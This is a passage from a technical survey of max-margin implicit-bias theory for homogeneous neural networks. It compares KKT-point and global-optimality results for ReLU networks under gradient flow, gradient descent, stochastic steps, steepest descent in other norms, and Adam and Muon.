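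This example depends on an exactly symmetric start. Suppose $L=3$ and each coordinate has the same weight in every layer, $w_1$ for the first and $w_2$ for the second. Then $1/w_1-1/w_2$ stays constant during training. If $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0.99$ at the start, $w_2$ never exceeds 99 while $w_1$ grows to infinity, so the network ends up using only the first coordinate, which is the global optimum.

The diagonal example also does not settle the question for fully connected ReLU networks, because there the weights between different coordinates start at zero but have nonzero gradients, so the network does not stay diagonal. Vardi and colleagues list deep fully connected ReLU networks among the cases where the KKT point can fail to be a local optimum, but they cite their two-layer theorem to support this.

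Their two-layer construction does extend to greater depth, although they don't spell this out. Put a hidden layer with one neuron and positive weights after the first hidden layer:

$$f(x)=b\,\sigma\bigl(a_1\sigma(\langle w_1,x\rangle)+a_2\sigma(\langle w_2,x\rangle)\bigr).$$

On the same two examples, the dead neuron and its outgoing weight $a_2$ never move. The limit has $w_1=(0,\alpha)$ and $a_1=b=\alpha$ with $\alpha^3=4$. Shortening $w_1$ by a small amount $\eta$, tilting it towards $x_1$ and using the dead neuron on $x_2$ lowers the squared norm by about $\alpha\eta$. The argument also works with more such layers or with extra neurons that are dead on the data. So for fully connected ReLU networks of every depth, there are datasets for which a set of initializations with positive probability leads to a KKT point that is not a local optimum. The case of deep fully connected ReLU networks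 whose neurons all have nonzero inputs remains open.

### One layer at a time

Vardi and colleagues also study a weaker problem. They fix all layers but one at their KKT values and minimize the norm of the remaining layer under the same margin constraints. In a linear network, the output is linear in each single layer, so this problem is convex and each layer of the KKT point is a global optimum. This holds at any depth, including for networks with sparse or shared weights. Any improvement requires changing at least two layers at once, as in the diagonal example.

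The four-example construction rules out a general result for ReLU networks, because rotating the neurons improves the first layer even with the other layers fixed. However, in a network of any depth, if all neurons in layer $l$ and above have nonzero inputs on every example, layer $l$ is a local optimum of the margin problem with the other layers fixed, though it may not be a global one.

The table collects these results. The entries marked with a star are inferences that add one-neuron layers to a two-layer example.

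| Network | Condition at the KKT point | All layers together | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | none | global optimum | global optimum |
| ReLU, fully connected, 2 layers | none | may not be local | may not be local |
| ReLU, fully connected, 2 layers | nonzero inputs | local, may not be global | local, may not be global |
| ReLU, diagonal, 3 or more layers | nonzero inputs | may not be local | local |
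| ReLU, fully connected, 3 or more layers | none | may not be local* | may not be local* |
| ReLU, fully connected, 3 or more layers | nonzero inputs | open | local, may not be global |

### A test for global optimality

For two-layer ReLU networks there is a test that tells whether a KKT point is a global optimum. Wang and Pilanci (2021), in *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation*, rewrite the max-margin problem as a convex program with one pair of vectors for each activation pattern. They prove that a KKT point of the original problem solves the convex one exactly when its multipliers $\lambda_i$ satisfy

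$$|H(u)|\le1\ \text{ for every unit vector } u,\qquad H(u)=\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\,\sigma(\langle u,x_i\rangle).$$

They use a slightly narrower definition of the subdifferential at kinks. $H$ is the function $G$ from the early phase with each label multiplied by $\lambda_i$. Neurons with nonzero weights at a KKT point always have $|H|=1$, so the test fails if a neuron pointing in some other direction would produce more output for the same norm.

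It is easy to see why passing the test is enough. Any feasible network with weights $\theta'$ satisfies

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\le\sum_i\lambda_iy_if(x_i;\theta')=\sum_ja_j'\|w_j'\|\,H(u_j')\le\tfrac12\|\theta'\|^2,$$

where $u_j'$ is the direction of $w_j'$. By Euler's identity the KKT point itself has $\frac12\|\theta\|^2=\sum_i\lambda_i$, so nothing feasible is smaller. In the example with the stuck neuron, both multipliers are 2. $H$ equals 1 in the vertical direction of the live neuron, but about 2.06 in the direction of $x_1$.

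Wang and Pilanci use the test to prove that gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network converges in direction to a global optimum when the data are orthogonally separable, meaning that inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have nonpositive ones. The result assumes a small enough balanced initialization with at least one suitable neuron for each output.

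### Data and architectures without bad KKT points

On some data every KKT point is optimal, and one can ignore the path that training took. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, prove this for two-layer leaky ReLU networks with fixed output weights $\pm1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal:

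$$R_{\min}^2\ \ge\ \frac{3}{\gamma^3}\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{R_{\min}^2}\;n\,\max_{i\ne j}|\langle x_i,x_j\rangle|,$$

where $\gamma$ is the slope for negative inputs and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest input norms.

The max-margin problem then has a single KKT point, which is its global optimum. At this point, every training example has margin exactly 1. Neurons with positive output weights are all identical, as are those with negative output weights, so the weight matrix has rank at most 2. The decision boundary is linear. The proof first shows that every multiplier $\lambda_i$ is positive and lies between fixed bounds. These bounds determine which examples fall on the steep side of each neuron, and the remaining problem is convex.

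In this setting, maximizing the margin in parameter space need not maximize the margin of the resulting linear classifier. The network has the same decision boundary as a linear classifier $z$, which satisfies the margin constraints but need not be the shortest vector that does. The norm of $z$ is at most $2/(\kappa+\gamma)$ times the smallest possible, where $\kappa^2$ is the ratio of the size of the smaller group of neurons to that of the larger. For equal groups and $\gamma=\frac12$, this factor is $\frac43$.

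The condition on the data is severe. For 100 Gaussian inputs and $\gamma=\frac12$, a rough calculation gives a required dimension of nearly $10^8$. The theorem does not cover ReLU, because the bound goes to infinity as $\gamma\to0$. Frei and colleagues also trained a network with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, which does not satisfy the condition, and measured the stable rank of the weights. The stable rank never fell below 74 with a standard initialization, but dropped to 3.25 with a smaller one.

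Changing the architecture can also remove KKT points that are not global optima. In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) study networks with a single input number and biases in the hidden layer. They add a skip connection $a_0x+b_0$ whose weights do not count towards the norm. Every KKT point is then a global optimum for all datasets with at least three label switches along the line and a mild condition on where the inputs lie. The proof uses the identity $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, which implies that reversing a neuron changes the output by a linear function. The skip connection can absorb this change without increasing the norm, so a neuron pointing the wrong way no longer prevents a KKT point from being globally optimal.

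Without the skip connection, the best functions are the same, but there are also suboptimal KKT points. For the inputs $-2,-1,1,2$ with labels $1,-1,1,-1$, and with biases left out of the norm, Drabik and colleagues find KKT points where half the squared norm is 11 or 7, while the minimum is 6. These results do not show that gradient flow reaches a KKT point, and the late-phase theorem does not cover networks with a skip connection.

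### Very wide two-layer networks

If a two-layer network has neurons pointing in every direction, it should be able to find whichever directions the best solution needs. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove a version of this in the limit of infinite width, where a distribution over weight vectors replaces the list of neurons. They measure functions by the variation norm, the infinite-width form of the total $\sum_j|a_j|\|w_j\|$. They make these assumptions:

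- each neuron's output is homogeneous of order two in its weights and has a Lipschitz gradient;
- the network can fit any labels on the training inputs;
- the initial distribution covers all directions;
- the distribution of the output over directions converges, and so do the relative weights that the loss puts on the examples.

The limiting function then has the largest margin for its variation norm.

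The idea behind the proof is consistent with the test above. Late in training, a neuron with direction $u$ and positive output grows at a relative rate proportional to $H(u)$, however small the neuron is. If $H$ were larger somewhere than in the directions of the neurons that produce the output, neurons in that region would eventually overtake the others, and training would not converge to the supposed limit. Full coverage ensures that such neurons exist. If all neurons start at the same point, they stay together and typically miss the optimum.

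The gradient assumption excludes ReLU but allows squared ReLU with fixed output signs. Chizat and Bach also give a partial theorem for ReLU with a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set, under a regularity assumption they call "arguably too strong". On a finite dataset, the early alignment that Boursier and Flammarion describe can remove the coverage the proof needs. Both theorems assume convergence, and neither gives a rate in width or time.

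The theory described training well in experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons. In one run with large initial weights and a small initial step size, the classifier first approached the kernel regime's prediction and much later moved to the max-margin classifier for the variation norm.

Ji and Telgarsky prove a finite-width counterpart, and they prove directional convergence instead of assuming it. The network is a sum of squared-ReLU neurons with fixed signs, and the inputs have norm at most 1. The covering condition requires that at some time $t_0$, every neuron is within $\varepsilon$ of its limiting direction and every unit vector is within $\varepsilon$ of a neuron of each sign. If it holds, the final normalized margin is within $4\varepsilon$ of the best margin at infinite width.

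This condition is demanding. Even $\varepsilon=0.05$ allows a loss of 0.2 in the margin, whose best value is at most 1. Covering the sphere this finely takes about 63 neurons of each sign in the plane and trillions in 10 dimensions. The neurons must also cover the sphere when they have almost stopped turning, but neuron alignment gathers them in a few directions.

The statement itself has a further problem, because it sets a neuron's limiting direction to zero if its share of the total weight vanishes. Taken literally, this forces every neuron to keep a positive share. Neurons of opposite sign would then have to end up close together, and a short calculation from the KKT conditions shows that the final margin could not exceed $4\varepsilon$. The condition is useful only if neurons with vanishing shares have limiting directions of their own, which directional convergence of the whole weight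 vector does not guarantee.

### What goes wrong at greater depth

Chizat and Bach write that their argument is specific to order two. At higher orders small neurons grow more slowly, so a large neuron in a poor direction can win. A three-layer diagonal network with the single example $(1,2)$ shows this (the calculation is not from their paper). Give the two coordinates weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, each the same in all three layers. After a change of time variable,

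$$\frac{dw_1}{ds}=w_1^2,\qquad\frac{dw_2}{ds}=2w_2^2.$$

Starting from $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0.4$, the first weight becomes infinite at $s=1$, when the second has only reached 2. The network ends up using only the first coordinate, with half the best possible margin. With two layers, it ends up using only the second coordinate whenever that coordinate's initial weight is not zero.

The test for global optimality also weakens with depth. Let $N_\lambda(\theta)=\sum_i\lambda_iy_if(x_i;\theta)$, which is the NCF with each label multiplied by $\lambda_i$. If the direction of a KKT point maximizes $N_\lambda$ over the unit sphere, the KKT point is a global optimum at any depth. Let $M$ be this maximum. Every feasible $\theta'$ satisfies $\sum_i\lambda_i\le N_\lambda(\theta')\le M\|\theta'\|^L$, and both inequalities are equalities at the KKT point, so no feasible point has a smaller norm.

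For wide two-layer ReLU networks, this condition is equivalent to the test of Wang and Pilanci. For networks of order above two, a global optimum can fail it. For example, the network $\frac13(\theta_1^3x_1+\theta_2^3x_2)$ with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both labelled 1, has its largest margin in the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, but this direction has the lowest NCF value among the NCF's KKT points with positive value. This extension of the test is an inference, and no published result uses it to show that a deep ReLU network reaches a global optimum.

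Convexity is also difficult to carry over from two layers. The output of a two-layer network is linear in the distribution of its neurons. A three-layer network loses this linearity for the first layer because a second nonlinearity acts on the sum over first-layer neurons. The closest infinite-width theory, *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), keeps the first-layer weights random and untrained, and treats each second-layer neuron as a point in a space of functions. It proves that the training loss converges at a linear rate but does not address the margin.

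Another route is to change the architecture so that the optimum becomes tractable. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) shows that, for a sum of enough separate ReLU networks, called branches, of any depth, finding the global optimum is equivalent to solving a convex program. The theorem does not establish whether gradient flow finds that optimum. The diagonal network above is also a sum of separate branches, one per coordinate, and gradient flow on it can stop at half the best margin.

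For deep networks in general, the guarantee is still convergence to a KKT point. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends that result to other forms of steepest descent and suggests that the KKT conditions might be the best characterization one can hope for in such non-convex problems. The 2026 analysis of Adam and Muon also states its margin results in terms of KKT points.

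## Other training methods and other architectures

Unlike gradient flow, practical training takes discrete steps and usually estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. It often uses Adam, a method that gives every weight its own step size, on networks with biases and skip connections. Theorists have extended the late-phase theorem to most of these settings, but often with an extra assumption that excludes ReLU.

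### Gradient descent with finite steps

Lyu and Li also proved a version of their gradient flow theorem for ordinary gradient descent. The total loss must fall below $\ell(0)$ at some step, as before. The step size must be small enough, though it may grow roughly like $1/\mathcal L$ as the loss falls. A slightly modified smoothed margin then never decreases, and every limiting direction is the direction of a KKT point.

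The proof also requires outputs that are twice continuously differentiable in the weights, except at the origin. This excludes ReLU and even squared ReLU, whose second derivative jumps from 0 to 2. Higher powers of ReLU qualify.

If the loss is smooth, with a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $K$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers it by at least $\eta(1-K\eta/2)\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$. No such bound holds when a step crosses a kink. On the function $|u|$, a step of size 0.1 from $u=0.01$ lands at $-0.09$, so the value rises from 0.01 to 0.09. Smaller steps don't remove the problem, because a step of size $\eta$ raises the value from any point closer than $\eta/2$ to the kink.

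### Stochastic steps as a noisy climb on the margin

*The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* gives a theorem that does cover ReLU, with batches of any size and any constant step size $\gamma$. It follows the direction $u_k=w_k/\|w_k\|$ of the weights $w_k$ after step $k$ instead of the loss. Because the network is homogeneous, the update of the direction has the form

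$$u_{k+1}=u_k+\bar\gamma_k\,(g_k+\xi_k)+O(\bar\gamma_k^2),\qquad \bar\gamma_k=\frac{\gamma}{n}\,\|w_k\|^{L-2}\sum_i|\ell'(q_i)|.$$

Here $g_k$ is the component orthogonal to $u_k$ of a weighted average of the label-signed subgradients at $u_k$, and $\xi_k$ is mean-zero noise from the choice of batch.

The effective step $\bar\gamma_k$ shrinks even though $\gamma$ is constant. For example, in a three-layer network with a weight norm of 5 and a smallest margin of 10 on an example that dominates the loss, the factor multiplying $\gamma/n$ is about $2\times10^{-4}$. If the weights grow in the same direction until that margin is 20, the factor falls to about $10^{-8}$. The effective steps still sum to infinity, since otherwise the weight norm could not grow without limit.

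Stochastic approximation theory shows that when noisy steps shrink in this way, the noise averages out and the sequence behaves in the long run like a solution of a differential inclusion. Here the inclusion describes steepest ascent of the normalized margin on the unit sphere. As under gradient flow, only the examples with the smallest margin contribute in the limit. The margin rises at a rate equal to the squared speed of the ascent, so it can stop rising only at a critical point.

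The theorem shows that, with probability one, the normalized margin converges and the distance from $u_k$ to the set of critical points goes to zero. It does not show that the direction converges to a single point. The critical points are KKT points if training uses Clarke subgradients, but automatic differentiation can return a value that is not a Clarke subgradient at a kink. For example, $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)$ equals $z$, but automatic differentiation gives it slope 0 instead of 1 at $z=0$ if the software sets $\sigma'(0)=0$. The theorem also covers this case, but the critical set may then be larger.

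The theorem's strongest assumption is that the normalized margin stays above some positive number for the rest of training. Under gradient flow, this holds once the loss is low enough, because the smoothed margin cannot decrease afterwards. There is no such guarantee for discrete steps on a ReLU network.

### A two-neuron classifier at large step sizes

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study a case small enough to show when the margin stays positive. The inputs are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. The network is

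$$f(x)=\sigma(wx+b)+\sigma(-wx+b)+g,$$

trained with gradient descent on the logistic loss. Its output weights are fixed, so it is homogeneous of order 1 in $(w,b,g)$ despite its biases.

Every perfect classifier satisfies $|w|>|b|$. In that region, each outer point activates one neuron, while the middle point activates both if $b>0$ and neither if $b\le0$. If $b\le-|w|$, both neurons are inactive on all three points, their parameters never change again, and the loss cannot fall below $\ln(27/4)\approx1.91$.

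A single gradient descent step can move a good classifier into this dead region. For example, with numbers that are not from the paper, at $w=4.9$, $b=0.1$ and $g=-1$ the network classifies all three points correctly and the total loss is 0.41, well below $\ln2$. Gradient flow from this point would bring the loss to zero. One gradient descent step with step size 10 instead leads to $w\approx5.26$ and $b\approx-5.74$, where both neurons are dead.

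Nguyen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if initially $|w|>|b|$ and the constant step size $\eta$ is at most half the initial $|w|$. Steps up to 1 are also safe if initially $2g<|w|+b$. These steps can exceed the edge of stability, which is 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. Above this level, gradient descent on a quadratic function diverges. Here the loss can rise and fall repeatedly, but $(|w|,b,g)$ still converges in direction to $(2,0,-1)$, and the loss behaves like $5/(\eta t)$ after $t$ steps. This direction is the global optimum of the max-margin problem, whereas the general theorem guarantees only a critical point and assumes that the margin stays positive.

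The limiting direction, $(2,0,-1)$, lies on a kink, because the middle point switches both neurons on or off at $b=0$. Nguyen and colleagues observe that $b$ keeps fluctuating around zero. Their formulas imply, though they do not say so, that the gradient never aligns with the weights. Late in training, the middle point has three times the influence of each outer point. The steps are then parallel to $(2,2,-1)$ when $b\le0$ and to $(2,-4,-1)$ when $b>0$, which are 42 and 61 degrees from the limiting direction. Twice as many steps have $b\le0$ as $b>0$, so the average step is parallel to $(2,0,-1)$.

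Very large steps can also succeed. From $(0.2,0.1,-0.1)$ with $\eta=256$, the loss starts at 1.94, jumps to 96 after one step and falls to about $10^{-14}$ after two. The paper proves that this pattern, called a catapult, occurs for a range of starting points. Despite the tiny loss, a direct calculation shows that the normalized margin after those two steps is only about a quarter of its maximum, and the gradient is by then too small to improve it in any realistic time.

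The results depend on the two neurons sharing the input weight $w$. If each neuron has its own input weight, even gradient flow can leave the region that contains the perfect classifiers, and the convergence theorem applies only to initializations close to the max-margin direction. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to distinguish the digits 3 and 5. Of 30 runs, 23 fitted the data and kept fitting it, and seven ended with every hidden neuron inactive. Neurons were still switching on and off late in training.

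### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length of step. Measuring the step in another norm changes this direction. The largest-entry norm $\ell_\infty$ gives sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same magnitude. The sum-of-absolute-values norm $\ell_1$ gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

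*Flavors of Margin* studies the flow version of each method on networks that are homogeneous and locally Lipschitz and admit a chain rule, which includes ReLU networks. It proves that once the total loss is below $\ell(0)$, every limiting direction is that of a KKT point of the max-margin problem with the method's own norm in place of the Euclidean one. For example, take a linear model $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ with the single example $(2,1)$ and label 1. The negative gradient is always parallel to $(2,1)$, so gradient descent moves along $(2,1)$, sign descent along $(1,1)$ and coordinate descent along $(1,0)$. Each of these directions maximizes the margin under its method's norm.

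The proof that the smoothed margin grows is shorter than Lyu and Li's. In any norm, the speed $\|\dot\theta\|$ equals the dual norm of the gradient, and the loss falls at rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$. For the exponential loss, Euler's identity and the definition of the dual norm give

$$L\,\mathcal L\log\frac1{\mathcal L}\le\langle\theta,-\nabla\mathcal L\rangle\le\|\theta\|\,\|\dot\theta\|.$$

Dividing the fall of the loss by $\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$ then yields

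$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L}=\frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}\ge L\frac{\|\dot\theta\|}{\|\theta\|}\ge L\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|,$$

so $\log(1/\mathcal L)/\|\theta\|^L$ never decreases. Whether the direction converges in a general norm is a separate matter, which the theorem leaves open.

### Adam and Muon

Adam keeps running averages $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its squared entries, and moves each weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt v$. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to $\pm1$, so Adam resembles sign descent. Muon takes the running average of each weight matrix's gradient and sets all its singular values to one.

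*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that Adam leads to a KKT point for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and that Muon leads to a KKT point for the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. The theorems cover continuous-time versions of the methods. They assume that the weights converge in direction to a limit with a positive margin and that the step size shrinks faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, or $t^{-2/3}$ for three layers. The network must also be continuously differentiable or, if it uses ReLU, have normalized subgradients that converge. These subgradients do not converge for gradient descent on the two-neuron classifier above. In runs on 2,048 handwritten digits, each method nevertheless reached the largest margin in its own norm with both ReLU and squared ReLU.

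The step-size condition is essential. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study Adam with step sizes proportional to $t^\alpha$ and without the small constant that software adds to the denominator. For $\alpha>\frac1L-\frac12$, which includes a constant step size when $L>2$, Adam stops resembling sign descent. The gradient shrinks so fast that contributions from early in training dominate $v$. All entries of $v$ then decay at the same fixed rate, so each weight $j$ keeps a permanent multiplier $\omega_j^{-1/2}$ on its step size, where $\omega_j$ depends on the whole training run.

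For ReLU networks, every limiting direction is then the direction of a KKT point of the problem that minimizes $\frac12\sum_j\sqrt{\omega_j}\,\theta_j^2$ under the usual constraints, provided that the loss goes to zero and the normalized margin stays above a positive constant. For deep linear networks with one output, Gronich and Vardi prove that no nonconstant convex function of the weights, fixed in advance, can replace this norm for every dataset and every choice of starting weights. In networks with one neuron per layer, changing only the starting weights can move the limiting direction continuously over a whole region of the sphere.

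For $\alpha$ between $\frac1L-1$ and $\frac1L-\frac12$, they recover the $\ell_\infty$ margin, again with ReLU allowed, if the gradient direction converges to a limit with no zero entries. A single dead neuron violates this condition because its gradient entries are zero.

Adam also lowers the loss much faster than gradient descent. Above $\alpha=\frac1L-1$, the loss falls roughly like $\beta_2^{t/2}$, where $\beta_2$ is the memory parameter of $v$. With the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$, it falls by a factor of $e$ about every 2,000 steps and reaches $10^{-20}$ after roughly 92,000 steps. Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 digit images, and the measured rates closely matched this prediction for $\alpha\ge-0.5$. The $\ell_\infty$ margin was largest for $\alpha=-0.7$, and it was small and decreasing for constant and slowly decaying step sizes. When they restored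 the usual constant of $10^{-8}$ in the denominator, it eventually outweighed $\sqrt v$. Adam should then behave like gradient descent, and the Euclidean margin did increase late in those runs.

### Biases, skip connections and normalization

A bias in the first layer does no harm, because it is the same as an extra input fixed at 1. A bias in a later layer breaks homogeneity. In the network

$$f(x)=a\,\sigma(wx+b)+c,$$

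doubling all the weights multiplies the ReLU term by four but $c$ only by two. One can repair the scaling by multiplying $c$ by four as well. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network quasi-homogeneous if some such choice of a separate rate for each weight scales the output uniformly. The class includes ReLU networks with biases, skip connections and normalization layers.

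Kunin and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the exponential loss leads, after rescaling, to a KKT point of a margin problem that penalizes only the weights with the highest rate. In the example, only $c$ has the highest rate. The theorem allows ReLU and uses the usual loss threshold, but it also assumes that the rescaled weights converge and that the network cannot separate the data when its highest-rate weights are close to zero. With these rates, the example never satisfies the separation condition (this is an inference), because whenever it can separate the data, it can also do so with $c$ arbitrarily close to zero, by letting the neuron respond to only one class. Wider networks can often separate the data without $c$. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that in that case training discards the highest-rate weights and minimizes the group with the next-highest rate.

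Penalizing only some weights can make a classifier fragile. Kunin and colleagues consider two balls of radius $r$ centred at opposite unit vectors $\pm\mu$, and a linear classifier whose coefficients are single weights in some coordinates and products of several weights in the others. Their theorem applies if $r$ exceeds $\rho$, the length of the part of $\mu$ in the product coordinates. For $\rho=0.5$ and $r=0.51$, their formulas give a distance of 0.15 between the decision boundary and the balls, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary max-margin classifier. As $r$ shrinks towards 0.5, the gap between the balls widens, but the distance from the boundary to the balls goes to zero.

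With a normalization layer before the output, only the last layer's weights count toward the norm. If the earlier layers are flexible enough, the global optimum of the multi-class problem maps all examples of each class to the same point in the last hidden layer, a pattern known as neural collapse. Kunin and colleagues note that training may instead end at a KKT point without this pattern.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* keeps the ordinary norm and limits how far the network may depart from homogeneity. A network is near-homogeneous of order $M$ if

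$$|\langle h,\theta\rangle-M f(x;\theta)|\le p'(\|\theta\|)$$

for every subgradient $h$, where $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $M$ with nonnegative coefficients. Euler's identity may therefore fail, but only by a term of lower order than the output. (The definition also bounds the size of the outputs and subgradients.) Biases, skip connections and activations such as GELU satisfy the condition, while normalization layers and softmax attention do not.

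In the example with output bias $c$, the order is 2 and the error in Euler's identity is $|c|\le\|\theta\|$. The general loss condition then requires the average loss to fall below $e^{-\|\theta\|}/n$ at some time, so the margin on every example must exceed the norm of the weights. As the weights grow in a good direction, the margin grows like $\|\theta\|^2$, which makes the condition easier to meet. Once it holds, a margin corrected for the error keeps increasing and the direction of the weights converges. Both conclusions hold for ReLU networks under gradient flow. The proof that the limit is a KKT point requires a continuously differentiable network, and the version for gradient descent requires a twice differentiable one. The margin problem uses the leading part of the network, which in the example is $a\,\sigma(wx+b)$ without $c$.

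The loss condition therefore rules out networks that need their output bias $c$ to classify the data correctly (an inference). If every margin exceeds $\|\theta\|$, the network still classifies every example correctly without $c$, since $|c|\le\|\theta\|$. A single ReLU neuron without $c$ can classify every example correctly only when all the labels are equal, so it meets the condition only on such data. Wider networks with the same kind of bias can meet it on data with both labels.

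The table lists what each result needs and what it concludes. "KKT point" refers to limiting directions throughout.

| Result | Network class | Algorithm | ReLU allowed? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Li | homogeneous, twice continuously differentiable | gradient descent | no | KKT point, Euclidean norm |
| *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* | homogeneous, definable | gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent, any constant step | yes | critical point of the normalized margin, if the margin stays positive |
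| Nguyen and colleagues | two ReLU neurons, three data points | gradient descent, constant or growing steps | yes | global max-margin direction, from explicit starts |
| *Flavors of Margin* | homogeneous | steepest descent flow in any norm | yes | KKT point for that norm |
| *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* | homogeneous, continuously differentiable | Adam and Muon in continuous time, fast-decaying steps | only if normalized subgradients converge | KKT point for the $\ell_\infty$ or spectral norm, if the direction converges |
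| Gronich and Vardi | homogeneous | Adam in continuous time, $\frac1L-1\le\alpha\le\frac1L-\frac12$ | yes | KKT point for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, if the gradient direction converges without zero entries |
| Gronich and Vardi | homogeneous | Adam in continuous time, $\alpha>\frac1L-\frac12$ | yes | KKT point for a weighted Euclidean norm that depends on the run, if the margin stays positive and the loss vanishes |
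| Kunin and colleagues | quasi-homogeneous | gradient flow | yes | KKT point for the highest-rate weights only, if the rescaled weights converge |
| *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* | near-homogeneous | gradient flow | yes | the direction converges |
| *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* | near-homogeneous, smooth | gradient flow and gradient descent | no | the direction converges to a KKT point for the leading part of the network |
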